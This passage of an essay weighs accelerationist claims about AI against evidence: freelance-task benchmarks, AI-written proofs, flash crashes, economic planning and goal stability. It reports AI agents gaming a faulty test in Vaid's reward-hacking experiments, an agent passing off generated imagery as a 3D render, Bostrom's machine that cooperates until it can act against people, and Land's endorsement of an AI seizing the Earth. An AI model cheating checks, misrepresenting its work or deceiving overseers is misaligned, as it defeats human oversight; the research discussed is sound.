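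Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety created the Remote Labor Index to test whether AI agents can do real freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test's 240 jobs took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. They come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Scale AI says the median job took about 11.5 hours and paid $200. Human judges compare the AI's result with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

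When the test appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of the jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, less than a year later. The older Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%. Part of the improvement comes from a better set-up, in which a second AI agent criticises the work and the first revises it.

Even so, Fable 5 failed more than 80% of the time. It redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the prongs were too crude for professional work. GPT-5.5, which succeeded 6.3% of the time, was asked for a 3D model and a realistic picture of a bathroom. The picture looked good because the agent had made it with an image generator, but the 3D model was a shapeless block.

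The agents may not yet be cheaper than professionals. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each job. If a client paid that much for every attempt, including the failures, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the average job was worth about $580. Opus 4.8 had a limit of $50, which comes to about $600 per acceptable result, so Fable 5 could do nearly twice as many of the jobs as Opus 4.8 but may not have done them more cheaply. These figures are upper limits, since many attempts cost less than the maximum, and clients could save money by giving the agents only the kinds of work they are good at. If Fable 5's success rate doubled on the same budget, it would cost less than the professional even with all its failures included.

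Someone also has to check the AI's work for errors like the fake bathroom. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which overestimated the success rates of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 two- to threefold. As long as AI judges are this inaccurate, checking is a bottleneck task. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) add that the jobs in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could replace a whole profession. Designers, for example, spend much of their week finding out what the client wants.

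Demand for freelancers is already changing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reported, from research with the freelance platform Upwork, that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours of work than other projects. This is consistent with AI making the remaining human tasks more valuable. But both companies profit from the use of AI, and other work could still fall even if AI projects are larger.

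### AI proofs and human mathematicians

Mathematics is a good test of Land's claim that thinking will outgrow human brains, because it is among the most demanding kinds of thinking and a proof is either valid or not.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That makes it difficult to argue that AI only rearranges what people have already written.

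In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers, although one can compute the very similar determinant. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI that month. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

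People still contributed a good deal. They posed all three problems, decided they were worth solving, and wrote the mathematics the models learned from. Some also guided the work. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano directed the team of AI agents behind that result in number theory. Others improved what AI produced. In October, an internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that she and her co-author Alman had simplified and strengthened the model's proof.

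Software can now do much of the checking. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and both proofs of VP ≠ VNP have versions for Lean, a program that verifies every step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement expresses the intended conjecture.

Whether these contributions are bottlenecks depends on what mathematics is for. If its purpose is for people to understand why a theorem is true, machines can't achieve that without people. But an engineer who only needs to know that a method works can rely on a verified proof that nobody has read. AI may also come to pose problems and judge their importance, since it already chooses some kinds of experiment more efficiently than the best human experts.

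The proofs are therefore strong evidence that machines can do some of the hardest human thinking, but they don't show that thinking as a whole is becoming redundant. Fable 5 came out only months before these proofs, and it couldn't finish a ring to a professional standard. The models behind the proofs may well be more capable, but the contrast also reflects how uneven AI is. Machines can do even the hardest mathematics before they can do work that seems easier. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less likely to succeed at jobs that took people longer. They still couldn't do some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would have taken a person hours.

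### How well Land's prediction fits

The proofs fit Land's forecast from the early 1990s better than they fit the left accelerationists' complaint about stagnation. Anyone who agreed with Williams in 2013 that capitalist innovation had stalled had little reason to expect the AI industry to prove the Riemann hypothesis 13 years later.

Land's account of wages as a cost that firms try to eliminate also fits the fall in hiring of young Americans, particularly since the losses are greatest where people use AI to do tasks for them. Andreessen's promise of endless new work fits the rest of the labour market better, since total employment has grown and young people have found more jobs in less exposed occupations, though not quite enough to offset the losses. Land's theory doesn't obviously explain why experienced workers in exposed jobs have kept up with everyone else, or why Danish firms with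 chatbots have as many employees as before. Bottleneck tasks could explain both. Srnicek and Williams are right that automation depends on wages as well as technology, as the cost of the Remote Labor Index jobs shows.

None of this refutes Land, because he gives no date by which labour should have become redundant, and in that respect his prediction is weaker than its rivals. A rise in experienced workers' pay wouldn't settle the matter either, because in Restrepo's model people whose work machines can't yet do may earn more and more until a machine can do it. The lawyer who earns $186 for signing a contract is benefiting from automation, and will continue to until a computer is allowed to sign. Pay in occupations where machines have taken over the last human task would be better evidence. If people there move to other jobs at similar wages, the economists who trust in comparative advantage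 and bottlenecks are right so far. If pay falls with the price of computing in one occupation after another, and displaced workers can't find anything better, step 3 is coming true.

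## Would only a superintelligence be able to run the economy?

Machines could do nearly all the work in a country while its parliament, shareholders and shoppers still decided what the work was for. Accelerationists rule this out in steps 2, 4 and 5 of their argument. They say that the loop between profit and technology leaves less and less time for human decisions, that the economy becomes too fast and complex for people to manage, and that only a superintelligence can then run it.

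"Managing" an economy could mean deciding what every firm makes and who gets it, or it could mean setting limits and repairing damage, as courts, central banks and safety inspectors do. Nobody has ever done the first well for a large modern economy, so people can't be losing the ability to do it. Steps 2 and 4 therefore matter only if people are losing the ability to set limits and repair damage.

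### Wiener's bottle factory

The core of step 2 dates from *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article about machines in general. Wiener argued that machines do some tasks far faster than people, so human criticism of them may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its operator. He was answering people who thought that a machine must always stay under human control because people built it and can interfere with it at any time.

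One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody wants, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The size of the loss depends on two things:

unsold bottles = bottles made per day × days until the owner finds out

If a factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and its owner takes 180 days to discover a problem, it will have made 1.8 million bottles by then. If new machinery works ten times as fast, the same delay means 18 million bottles, and the owner would have to discover the problem within 18 days to lose no more than before. Faster machines therefore need faster supervision, but people still work at the same speed.

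The owner has an off switch throughout, but it is useless unless the owner knows when to press it. Wiener compares this position to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient can't stand up.

Wiener adds that two controllers on very different time scales get in each other's way, whichever is faster. When a shower takes ten seconds to respond, for example, the bather turns the tap too far, gets scalded, and turns it too far back. Corrections that steady a system when they are prompt can make its swings bigger when they are late. A slow regulator may therefore be worse than none, which is a stronger claim than Land's complaint that deliberation comes too late.

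### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2.32 pm on 6 May 2010, a fund manager's computer program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. Among the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They soon resold the contracts, largely to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume of trading, which made the program sell faster.

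The price fell by about 3% in four minutes, and the fall spread to ordinary shares. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, about 9%. Shares in some well-known companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. By three o'clock most prices were back to normal. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), American regulators published their full findings on 30 September, almost five months after a crash that lasted about half an hour, a delay that fits Wiener's warning.

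A simple rule helped stop the crash. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the futures exchange's computers automatically suspended trading in the contract for five seconds. By then, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, orders to buy the main fund that tracks the index had fallen to a quarter of their level that morning. After the pause, buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the original program kept selling until 2.51.

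Nobody needed to understand the crash to stop it. People couldn't intervene during those minutes, but they had decided beforehand what the exchange should do. The crash therefore supports Wiener on speed but counts against step 4. It is a favourable case, though, because traders lose little by waiting five seconds, whereas a hospital or a power grid can't stop while everyone thinks.

### Price jumps too quick to notice

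Much shorter events are more plausibly beyond human control. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 sudden jumps in American share prices from 2006 to 2011, about a dozen for every trading day. To count as a jump, a price had to move at least ten times in a row in the same direction and change by more than 0.8%, all in less than one and a half seconds. One crash illustrated in the paper lasted 25 milliseconds.

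Johnson and colleagues compare these times with human reactions. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a warning and act on it. The sizes of jumps that last longer than a second follow the same statistical pattern as price movements over days and weeks. The pattern broke down when they included shorter jumps. They interpret the break as the point where people stop trading and only machines continue.

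Their model explains why an all-machine market might be jumpier. Each trader picks a strategy based on recent price movements. Programs that have to act within milliseconds can't consider much history, so they have few strategies to choose from. In the model, traders who look at the last three movements share 16 basic strategies, while those who look at the last nine have 1,024. If 500 traders share 16 strategies, about 31 use each one and buy or sell together. *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release on the published version of the study, calls such a group a "cyber mob". With a hundred times as many traders, price swings become a hundred times as large in a crowded market, but only ten times as large in an uncrowded one.

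In this model, increasing diversity by adding some traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones cuts the jumps roughly tenfold. This is a problem for step 5, because putting a single system in charge would normally reduce that diversity.

Later research casts doubt on the idea of a separate machine world. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that in at least 60% of the jumps studied, one order accounted for most of the price change. A large order can do this when few people are offering to take the other side, because it uses up the best offers and moves on to worse ones. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 jumps among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 jumps happened on one day in January, nearly all in American Airlines shares, as traders who had bet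 on falling prices rushed to buy. The paper also traces many jumps to momentary shortages of offers, which humans as well as machines can cause.

Whatever its cause, a jump is over before anyone can respond, and Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades. Yet the stock market has kept working through tens of thousands of these jumps, even though people had no control over individual ones. Each jump directly affected only a single share. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) reports that they were still happening about a dozen times a day, and were so common that many market participants had stopped keeping track.

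Finance is also an extreme case because it deals almost entirely in information. A power station takes years to build however quickly a computer approves it, and a parliament can hold hearings in the meantime. Step 2 is true of share trading and increasingly true of software, but much less true of physical infrastructure.

### Why complexity might require a machine

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, gave the argument from complexity its most exact form. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), says that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the different things that can go wrong. Stafford Beer, who designed Project Cybersyn in Chile, built much of his work on it. In its simplest version:

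number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose a greenhouse has to cope with eight levels of outdoor temperature and eight of humidity, which makes 64 kinds of weather. The gardener has one dial with eight positions. At any one position, each kind of weather produces different conditions inside. At least one position has to serve for eight or more kinds of weather, so the plants will experience at least eight different climates, however clever the gardener is.

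| Kinds of disturbance | Responses available | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 640 | 64 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |

The strongest case for step 5 starts from the third row. An economy run by billions of AI agents could go wrong in far more ways than today's, while a parliament can pass only a limited number of laws a year, so the range of outcomes that people can't prevent keeps growing. A regulator could keep up only if its capacity grew as fast as the economy, which no human institution can achieve but a superintelligence might.

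The law is sound, but it may not require a superintelligence, for two reasons. First, many disturbances don't matter or cancel each other out, as when one shop runs short of red socks and another has too many. Second, and more importantly, the law is about the total number of responses and doesn't require one regulator to have them all. If one gardener controls a heater with eight settings and another controls a humidifier with eight, together they have 64 combinations, which could be enough to keep the greenhouse's climate steady. Neither has to understand the whole greenhouse, provided that the heater has little effect on humidity and the humidifier little effect on temperature.

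### How competition could hand over the decisions

Even if the economy doesn't need a superintelligence to run it, competition might put one in charge. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2018) describes a thought experiment in which this happens without anyone plotting it or making a programming error. He assumes that engineers can already make AI pursue the goals they choose, that technology is extremely advanced, and that governments leave markets alone.

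Firms that grow fastest come to dominate such an economy, and growth depends mainly on the earnings a firm keeps. In simplified form, Pueyo writes these as:

*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

*F* is what the firm produces, *wL* is wages, *iK* is the dividends and interest it pays to households, *δK* is wear on its equipment and *g* is tax. Every term after *F* is a cost that slows growth. A firm can keep more by replacing its workers or its highly paid managers with machines, and more still by paying nothing to its owners. If two firms start at the same size and one grows by 5% a year and the other by 10%, the second is four times as large after 30 years.

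So the process eventually removes everyone, including the rich. Pueyo compares people who kept drawing profits from such firms to parasites on a host that processes information better than they do, and he doubts that this could last. Selection among firms produces the goal of endless growth without any programmer having to choose it. O'Neill and colleagues take up his warning and conclude that making AI serve human values requires first building an economy that serves them.

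This is a better argument for human redundancy than for rule by one machine, because it ends with many automated firms competing. Pueyo isn't sure that the whole economy would grow as fast as possible if each firm did. The argument also depends heavily on firms paying for their own expansion, because a firm that will never pay its investors anything can't easily raise money from them. The AI industry increasingly relies on borrowing, which gives lenders influence they wouldn't have over Pueyo's firms. His assumption that governments don't intervene matters even more, since a tax or an ownership law can change which firms grow.

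### Nobody runs the economy now

Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), written against central planning, challenges the assumption that an economy needs someone to run it. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is never all in one place. It consists largely of facts about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which customer will accept a late delivery. Much of it would be out of date by the time it reached a ministry.

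Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, perhaps because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Its price rises, so manufacturers all over the world use less tin or look for substitutes, and almost none of them need to know why it became scarce. In effect, Hayek's answer to Ashby's law is that millions of people, each with a few responses, can together have enough variety.

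If Hayek is right, step 5 is mistaken in assuming that someone has to run the economy. But prices coordinate people badly when they leave something out, such as the cost of pollution, and they didn't prevent the crash of 2008. A market also doesn't need human traders. Pueyo's automated firms could respond to the price of tin, so Hayek's argument gives a reason to reject step 5 but doesn't rule out step 6.

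### Could a computer replace prices?

In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued against Hayek that socialist planners could find the right prices by trial and error. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he thought computers had settled the matter, because planners could use them to solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a calculating device from the age before electronics, though he admitted that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer.

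The American statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how much computing this would take, in his 2012 essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. He treated planning as linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits. A bakery, for example, could use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to bake with a given amount of flour and oven time. The work grows very quickly with the number of quantities the plan has to settle, roughly as that number raised to the power 3.5. By Shalizi's generous estimate, a desktop computer could settle about 12 million in a minute, roughly one for each kind of product in the Soviet economy. But a plan also has to cover where and when each product is needed, since coal in Moscow in January is no use in Vladivostok in June. If that makes a thousand times as many quantities, about 12 billion, the time becomes:

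1,000^3.5 ≈ 32 billion minutes ≈ 60,000 years

This barrier was always temporary. If computers doubled in speed every two years, then after about 32 years the calculation would take less than a year instead of 60,000. Planners could also save time by dividing the work among many computers and by using the fact that most products need only a few of the 12 million others as inputs.

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written solution to a problem that *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), by the mathematician Sophie Huiberts, counts among the two big open problems in optimisation. The solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the figures have. It hardly affects Shalizi's estimate, because digits were never the main difficulty. In his formula, doubling the number of correct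 digits only doubles the time, while doubling the number of products multiplies it by about 11. A lower exponent on the number of products would make far more difference. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method with an exponent of about 2.37, which on the same reckoning would cut 60,000 years to about 25, although methods of this kind are often slow in practice.

Shalizi had other objections that no algorithm can resolve. Linear programming assumes that making twice as much takes twice the inputs, which is false wherever large factories are more efficient than small ones. The planner also needs to know what to maximise, and people disagree about that. He doesn't think markets find the best plan either.

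On both Lange's and Hayek's views of planning, a superintelligence would add little. Lange thought planning was mostly calculation, in which case a large but quite unintelligent computer could do it. Hayek thought the difficulty was that the information isn't available in one place, and greater intelligence can't replace missing information. A defender of step 5 could reply that a superintelligence would put sensors everywhere and guess the rest better than anyone else. That might work in today's economy, but the economy a superintelligence would have to plan would be different.

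### A planner among equals

Firms are likely to have whatever AI a planner has. Suppose each firm's AI can choose among ten courses of action. Three firms then have 1,000 possible combinations between them, and six have a million. By Ashby's law, a planner facing six firms might need a million responses to guarantee a single result. Improvements in AI give the planner more responses, but they also give every firm more ways to surprise it.

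Firms would also have reasons to mislead a superintelligent planner. Soviet factory managers routinely understated what they could produce to get an easier target the following year. A planner much cleverer than those managers might have caught them, but it would have less advantage over a factory run by a system as capable as itself.

A planner could escape this problem by being the only superintelligence. But it would then rule because it had got ahead of its rivals or because a government had banned them, not because the economy was too complex for anything else to run. Step 5 therefore presents a question about power as one about administrative necessity. Land, who expects intelligence to be dispersed, thinks such a ruler might abort the singularity.

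People can also reduce the economy's variety instead of matching it. The last row of the table shows a regulator who still has only eight responses but faces only eight kinds of disturbance, because something has kept the other 56 out. Trading halts, speed limits, fire doors and bank reserve requirements all work this way, and none of them requires the regulator to predict what will happen.

Rules can fail when events differ from those they were written for. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares the funds held, despite safeguards that regulators had introduced after 2010. Exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than a thousand times, which made it even harder to work out what the funds were worth. So step 4 may come true wherever new kinds of failure appear faster than people can write rules for them. But even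 if people can't manage an economy, it doesn't follow that a single machine can, and still less that one must, since a system can work without a manager, as the English language does.

### Losing influence without a ruler

Even without step 5, the people in the story are still at risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how step 4 could lead to something like step 6 without a takeover, a conspiracy or a single machine in charge.

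They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does most of the work. Firms need customers, and most customers have money because they work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them content. Nobody has seen how a modern state behaves when it doesn't need its population, although the authors see a hint of it in countries that live on oil revenue and can afford to ignore their citizens. (Norway is an obvious exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil.)

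AI could remove this dependence one sensible decision at a time. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because a competitor does. Students stop training for a profession they expect machines to take over, which gives employers another reason to buy the machines. A ministry uses AI to draft its regulations. Each system may do exactly what its user asked, while people as a whole have less and less effect on what happens.

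Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but lose their share of influence. If human incomes grow by 2% a year in an economy that grows by 10%, people will be 2.7 times as rich after 50 years, but their share of income will have fallen from 100% to about 2%. Markets would mostly serve whoever controlled the other 98%. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

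The paper argues that if voters used the state to protect themselves, they would move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens would lose the power they had when the state depended on their taxes, and the state would gain power over them because they would depend on its payments. Meanwhile, the companies paying the tax would use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

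This is convincing as an argument that people could lose influence without being conquered, but less convincing as a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Chip factories and power grids need stable societies. If millions of people lost their incomes, the upheaval might interrupt the progress displacing them, or give voters a reason to act while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues also can't yet say how far the process has gone. They suggest measuring AI's share of national income separately from that of workers and owners, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

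### Markets and swarms of AI agents

If step 5 is wrong, many AI agents would probably run the economy instead, dealing with one another under rules people wrote. Researchers have begun to test how such groups behave.

Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market for *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which some AI agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search for sellers worked perfectly, but they did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product, although nobody had designed the market to reward speed. If real agents shopped like this, sellers would have the same reason as high-frequency traders to race one another.

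In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry about how easily trouble could spread from an economy of agents to the human one. They think such an economy is emerging without a plan and with few barriers around it, and that people should design it deliberately. The pause that helped end the flash crash is a small example of the kind of barrier they mean.

The largest experiments so far are about cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 of them, with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty, and only code that broke the instructions could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated. The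 share was 94% among agents that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Within a few rounds, 30% of the agents were cheating. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. The cheating spread without any agent being in charge or having to plan it. This is the kind of drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear, although it happened in a programming exercise, not a market, and stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem. Results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

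The experiments are also a small test of whether a group of machines needs a more intelligent supervisor. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only one cheat in 172. Even so, about a third of the agents that saw the rejected cheats went on to cheat. Warnings from ordinary agents worked much better when nothing had yet marked the cheat as accepted. With one cheat in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after a second warning only two did.

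## Would a superintelligence keep human goals, and can the process be slowed?

Many of Vaid's agents disregarded their instructions, and according to step 6 of the argument, a superintelligence would disregard human goals too. If that happened because its makers had failed to give it the goals they intended, better engineering could prevent it. Land thinks engineering can't help, because no goal that people give to a sufficiently intelligent machine will last.

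The argument also assumes that nobody will stop the process before it gets that far, although many people in the AI industry spent the second half of 2026 trying to slow it down.

### Any goal with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard account of how intelligence and goals are related. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and goals would be two axes at right angles on a graph of possible minds. A superintelligence could devote itself to calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on an island.

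A very intelligent system could still want something pointless. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill doesn't settle what the ends should be. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who dislikes pain as much as anyone but doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Most people would call him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning how to get what he wants.

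Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His claim is also only about what is possible, not what is easy. He thinks engineers might be able to build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that one devoted to calculating pi would probably be easier to build.

The pi machine could still be dangerous, because an agent with almost any goal can usually achieve more if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent and acquires better technology and more resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Even a machine whose goal was to make only 32 paperclips might keep using resources to recheck that it had really made 32. The pi machine might cooperate with people while this brought it more digits, and act against them once it expected more digits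 without them.

Bostrom therefore offers a way to reach step 6 without Land's theory of capital, but on his account the outcome depends on which goal the builders manage to instil. For Land it doesn't. (Nor would a machine that kept its goals guarantee a good outcome. Its goals might be those of one company, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even to obedient machines.)

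### Land's reply

Land answered in short blog posts, later collected in the book *Xenosystems*. He accepts instrumental convergence and takes it much further. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described the same tendencies as "basic AI drives". The central claim of Land's post "Against Orthogonality", quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, is that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". The argument below is put together from several posts.

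1. More intelligence helps with almost any goal, so any advanced mind will seek it.
2. In nature, every final goal began as a means to something else and then outgrew it.
3. A mind that can redesign itself will also examine and revise its goals.
4. Minds that put their own improvement first will outcompete minds that hold back for the sake of something else.
5. The only goal that lasts is therefore intelligence itself.

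The desire for sex is a good example of the second premise. Evolution gave people this desire because sex leads to children, but people want sex for its own sake and use contraception. The third premise comes mainly from Land's post "Stupid Monsters", where he doubts that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible, since thinking at that level would also affect the thinker.

"Pythia Unbound" applies the argument to a scenario that worries AI safety researchers. Engineers build an AI that answers questions and reward it by pressing a button. The AI takes over the Earth to have the button pressed forever. Land urges the machine to forget the button, improve its own mind and rebuild the solar system as a computer. People lose in both versions. The researchers blame a badly chosen goal, but Land, who sides with the machine, thinks any real superintelligence would abandon the goal it was given.

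### From useful to final

Intelligence helps with every goal, but that doesn't make it the only goal. Petrol is similarly useful for almost every car journey, though buying it is rarely the purpose of the trip.

Bostrom argues, by contrast, that a machine that can foresee the effect of losing its goal has a strong reason to protect that goal while it grows. Suppose the pi machine doubles its computing power every year for 30 years before it starts to calculate. It will then have about a billion times as much as it began with. It will produce digits of pi a billion times faster if that is still its goal, but none if it has come to value only intelligence. During those 30 years, an observer couldn't tell a machine that kept its goal from the one Land describes, so an AI's pursuit of computing power is not evidence for his view.

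His premise about nature also works against his conclusion. If final goals are means that outgrew their purpose, there should be many of them. People, for example, care about friendship, music and chess as well as knowledge. Nature also doesn't always favour intelligence. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

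Competition is a better reason to expect Land's result, but how strong a reason depends on how much the other goal slows growth. For example, suppose two machines could each grow by 10% a year. The first puts everything into growth, while the second diverts 1% of its growth to computing pi and so grows by 9.9%. After a century, the first machine is only about 10% larger. If the second had diverted half its growth, the first would be about a hundred times larger. So competition quickly eliminates a goal only if it greatly slows growth. Competition would also have to continue indefinitely, because a machine that had beaten all its rivals could use its resources for any goal.

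The premise about self-revision is the most convincing. In *Book review: Xenosystems* (2024), Jessica Taylor is sympathetic to Land but doubts that he has ruled out the paperclip maker. In the discussion below the review, Taylor says that both orthogonality and Land's alternative are wrong models, because learning changes goals. A medieval physician who wanted to balance her patients' humours, for example, couldn't have kept that goal after learning modern medicine. She would have had to decide what she had really wanted, and would probably have said health. Learning would have changed her goal, but not into a desire for knowledge above everything else.

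Land tries to close this gap in his post "Will-to-Think", which Taylor considers probably his best on the subject. Safety researchers often say that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can see what he would do after taking it. Land imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing it would be self-defeating, since people have no better way than intelligence to work out what is right.

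One reader of the review objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a way of becoming more intelligent that is less likely to change his values, or first work out what it would mean to preserve them. A machine would have an even easier option, because it could test the pill on a copy of itself.

Land adds that nobody can think about whether to take the pill without having already sided with thinking. But people who consult a map before deciding whether to travel don't value maps above everything else. Land is again mistaking something useful for a final goal. His argument also makes his position hard to dispute, since he can count every argument against it as a concession. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), a reply to Land, Reza Negarestani seems to have this sort of move in mind when he attacks positions that protect themselves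 against reasons.

Even if Land were right about where values come from, people would not have to share his. Pollack points out that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose any goal, including loving his neighbour. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) calls Land the sharpest thinker of accelerationism but proposes answering him with a moral outlook that keeps human agency.

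### Would a machine see the world as it is?

Land welcomes a superintelligence partly because he expects it to escape the limits of human thought. Immanuel Kant argued that the mind orders whatever it perceives with its own concepts, such as cause and effect, so people know things only as they appear. Land thinks an artificial mind could know things as they are in themselves.

Vincent Lê objected to this in a 2018 essay on the television series *Westworld*, arguing that an artificial mind would have limiting categories too. An eye and a radio telescope pick out different things in the same sky, and a superintelligence would likewise depend on particular sensors, a finite memory and some way of deciding what to ignore. It might understand far more than people do, but it would still have a point of view. The objection weakens Land's reasons for welcoming the outcome more than it weakens his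 prediction, because a mind doesn't need perfect access to reality to take over from people.

Negarestani goes further and denies that a superintelligence could be wholly alien. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Lê, 2019) sets out his argument from *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He argues that a machine that pursues goals, revises its values and improves itself must know itself, and that only minds that share a language and can ask one another for reasons can do so. An artificial general intelligence would therefore resemble people in the respects that matter most for thinking, even if it was nothing like them in others.

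Lê takes Land's side in that dispute and thinks Negarestani partly attacks a straw man. The success of language models, which learned from human writing, gives Negarestani's view some support. But con artists speak the same language as their victims and understand them very well without sharing their goals, so a shared language doesn't guarantee shared goals.

### What training has achieved so far

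AI companies already try to give their models lasting values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Models also improved when trained on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but made no difference in separate audits.

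Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which he wrote for another Anthropic team that December. He reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

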